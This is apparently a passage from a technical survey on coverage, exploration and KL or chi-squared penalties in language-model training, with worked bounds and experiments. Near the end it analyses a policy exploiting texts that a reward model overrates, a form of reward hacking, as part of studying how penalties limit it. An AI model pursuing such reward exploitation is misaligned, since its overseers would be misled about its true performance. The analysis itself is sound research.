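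Pretraining minimises log loss, which differs from the KL divergence between the data and the model only by a constant. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio above, while the coverage profile describes its tail. The average limits the tail through

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\log(N/e)}$$

but this is too weak for long texts. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. To guarantee a coverage failure of at most 10%, the bound then asks for about $e^{100}$ samples.

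Coverage is often much better than this because rare omissions can dominate the loss. Suppose one text in 1,000 has some property and the training set contains 500 texts. There is a 61% chance that none of them has the property. In that case, a model fitted to the observed frequency gives the property zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model misses only 0.1% of texts.

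The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* generalises this case. If the model class contains the true distribution of the data, the model with the highest likelihood can have good coverage even when its loss is uselessly large. A model that gives a training text less than $1/N$ of its true probability loses at least $\log N$ in log-likelihood on that text relative to the true distribution, so a model that does this often cannot have the highest likelihood. For models with few fixed features and a linear output layer, the coverage bound depends only logarithmically on text length, while the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length.

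The training algorithm also affects coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same kind of model, a single pass of stochastic gradient descent can give poor coverage on long texts because some prompts produce much larger gradients than others. Normalising the gradients removes this dependence on length.

The measurements come from small models trained on a graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted the success of best-of-N better than the divergence did. The coverage profile is harder to use on a real pretrained model because computing it requires the true probability of each text. The theory also assumes that the pretraining data cover the task.

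### What coverage costs an algorithm that explores

Reinforcement learning can adapt its samples to the rewards it sees, unlike best-of-N. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that poor coverage still limits it. They study linear softmax policies

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

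where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty and $\phi$ is a fixed set of $d$ features. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. The theorems assume that some $\theta$ gives the optimal penalised policy.

They count two costs separately, the number of responses that receive a reward label and the number of responses sampled from the model. An algorithm that simply samples from its current policy can need about $C_{\text{cov}}$ labels, because it must stumble on a good response. Deliberate exploration can reduce the labels to a number polynomial in $d$, whatever the coverage. But nothing can reduce the sampling cost in the same way. In the hard case, one prompt has a single hidden good response, and the algorithm must either search a parameter space that is exponentially large in $d$ or draw from the base model until the response appears. Unless the algorithm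 labels a constant fraction of all possible responses, it therefore needs on the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\right\}$$

samples when rewards have a range of 1 and $d$ is at least $\beta^{-3}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second term is only about 148, so the bound becomes severe only under weaker penalties.

The SpannerSampling algorithm has a matching dependence on coverage. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests labels only for pairs whose feature differences are unlike those of the pairs already labelled. It then fits a linear reward and samples from the corresponding softmax policy, ignoring the estimated reward in directions where the labelled pairs leave it uncertain. It obtains these samples by drawing responses from the base model and rejecting most of them.

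With $d = 10$, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and the target accuracy both 0.1, the theorem requires about 10,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a coverage coefficient of 100, it also requires about $10^{12}$ samples. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve such a guarantee in polynomial time if it explores only with softmax policies of the form above, so the extra sampling and rejection are essential.

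Exploring token by token can help a great deal. If the desired policy doubles the probability of each of 100 tokens, the coefficient is $2^{100}$ for the whole response but 2 for each token. A second algorithm depends on the token-level coefficient, but it also assumes that the optimal policy has the same linear form at every token.

### Exploration bonuses from hidden features

SpannerSampling's test for unfamiliar pairs can also serve as a practical bonus. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) average a language model's last-layer hidden states over all the tokens of a response to get a feature vector $h$, and compress it to 512 dimensions. The bonus is $h^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}h$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is computed from the responses already chosen for the same prompt. This is the square of the uncertainty term in REP-UCB's bonus.

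In the first experiments, language models generated a large pool of answers, and the bonus decided which ones to check. For Qwen-2.5-14B, this improved the average number of checks before a correct answer by more than 50% compared with checking in random order, on each of two mathematics sets, a programming set and a number puzzle. Stronger models benefited almost uniformly, but a model with 0.5 billion parameters gained nothing or did worse, which fits the idea that the bonus depends on the quality of the features. The bonus also failed to help when a high sampling temperature produced incoherent answers, which look novel but aren't useful.

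This reduces the number of checks but not the computation, since the model still has to generate the whole pool. The saving could be large where checks are expensive. For generated protein sequences, the average number of checks needed to find a plausible one fell from 240 to 6.7, although the checks used a structure-prediction program instead of laboratory tests.

Tuyls and colleagues then added the bonus to the reward during training. This addresses a concern of Ni and colleagues, who cite evidence that reinforcement learning often just reweights what a model can already do. Standard training of Qwen-2.5-7B improved its success with a few samples but made it worse than the base model with many. Training with the bonus preserved or improved success with many samples. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 80 samples from the model trained with the bonus did as well as 256 from the model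 with standard training, though the competition has only 30 questions.

On a set of mathematics problems, the new model's responses were also less likely under the base model, whereas standard training had made responses more likely. These measurements suggest that hidden features can guide a search beyond the base model's usual answers. The guarantees for linear policies do not apply to these features, because training changes the features and nobody has shown that rewards are linear in them.

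### What KL and chi-squared penalties guarantee

Most of these methods penalise the KL divergence from a reference policy. The policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the denominator is at least 1, so no response becomes more than $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely as under the base model. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is about 22,000. The limit protects against large changes, but it can also keep correct answers rare when the base model almost never gives them. If correct answers earn 1 and others 0, the optimal policy is correct 99.6% of the time when the base model is correct 1% of the time, but only 2.2% of the time when the base model is correct once in a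 million.

The guarantee applies to the exact optimum, and it weakens quickly as the penalty shrinks. Ackermann and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, which gives a limit of 485 million even if rewards have a range of only 1. Wolf and colleagues used $\beta = 0.0001$, which raises the limit to $e^{10{,}000}$ for the same range.

A small KL divergence also does not ensure that the reward model stays accurate. Suppose the reward model is exact except on a group of texts that make up one millionth of the base model's output, which it overrates by 1. A policy that produces such texts half the time is only 6.2 nats from the base model. Best-of-N with 8,192 samples can move the policy further, up to about 8 nats. The theorem by Aouad and colleagues excludes this case because its normal distribution makes large rewards exponentially rare.

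The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, familiar from the coverage bounds, reacts much more strongly to such a shift. It is about 250,000 for the policy above. As in those bounds, it limits how large a reward-model error $\varepsilon$ can become under the new policy:

$$\left|\mathbb E_\pi[\varepsilon]\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\left(1+\chi^2\right)\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\varepsilon^2]}$$

A policy with a chi-squared divergence of at most 100 can therefore produce the overrated texts at most about 1% of the time. The bound requires only a small average squared error on the base model's responses, and training on such responses minimizes something close to that error. But if the correct answers are just as rare, the same divergence limit also keeps the policy from giving them more than about 1% of the time.
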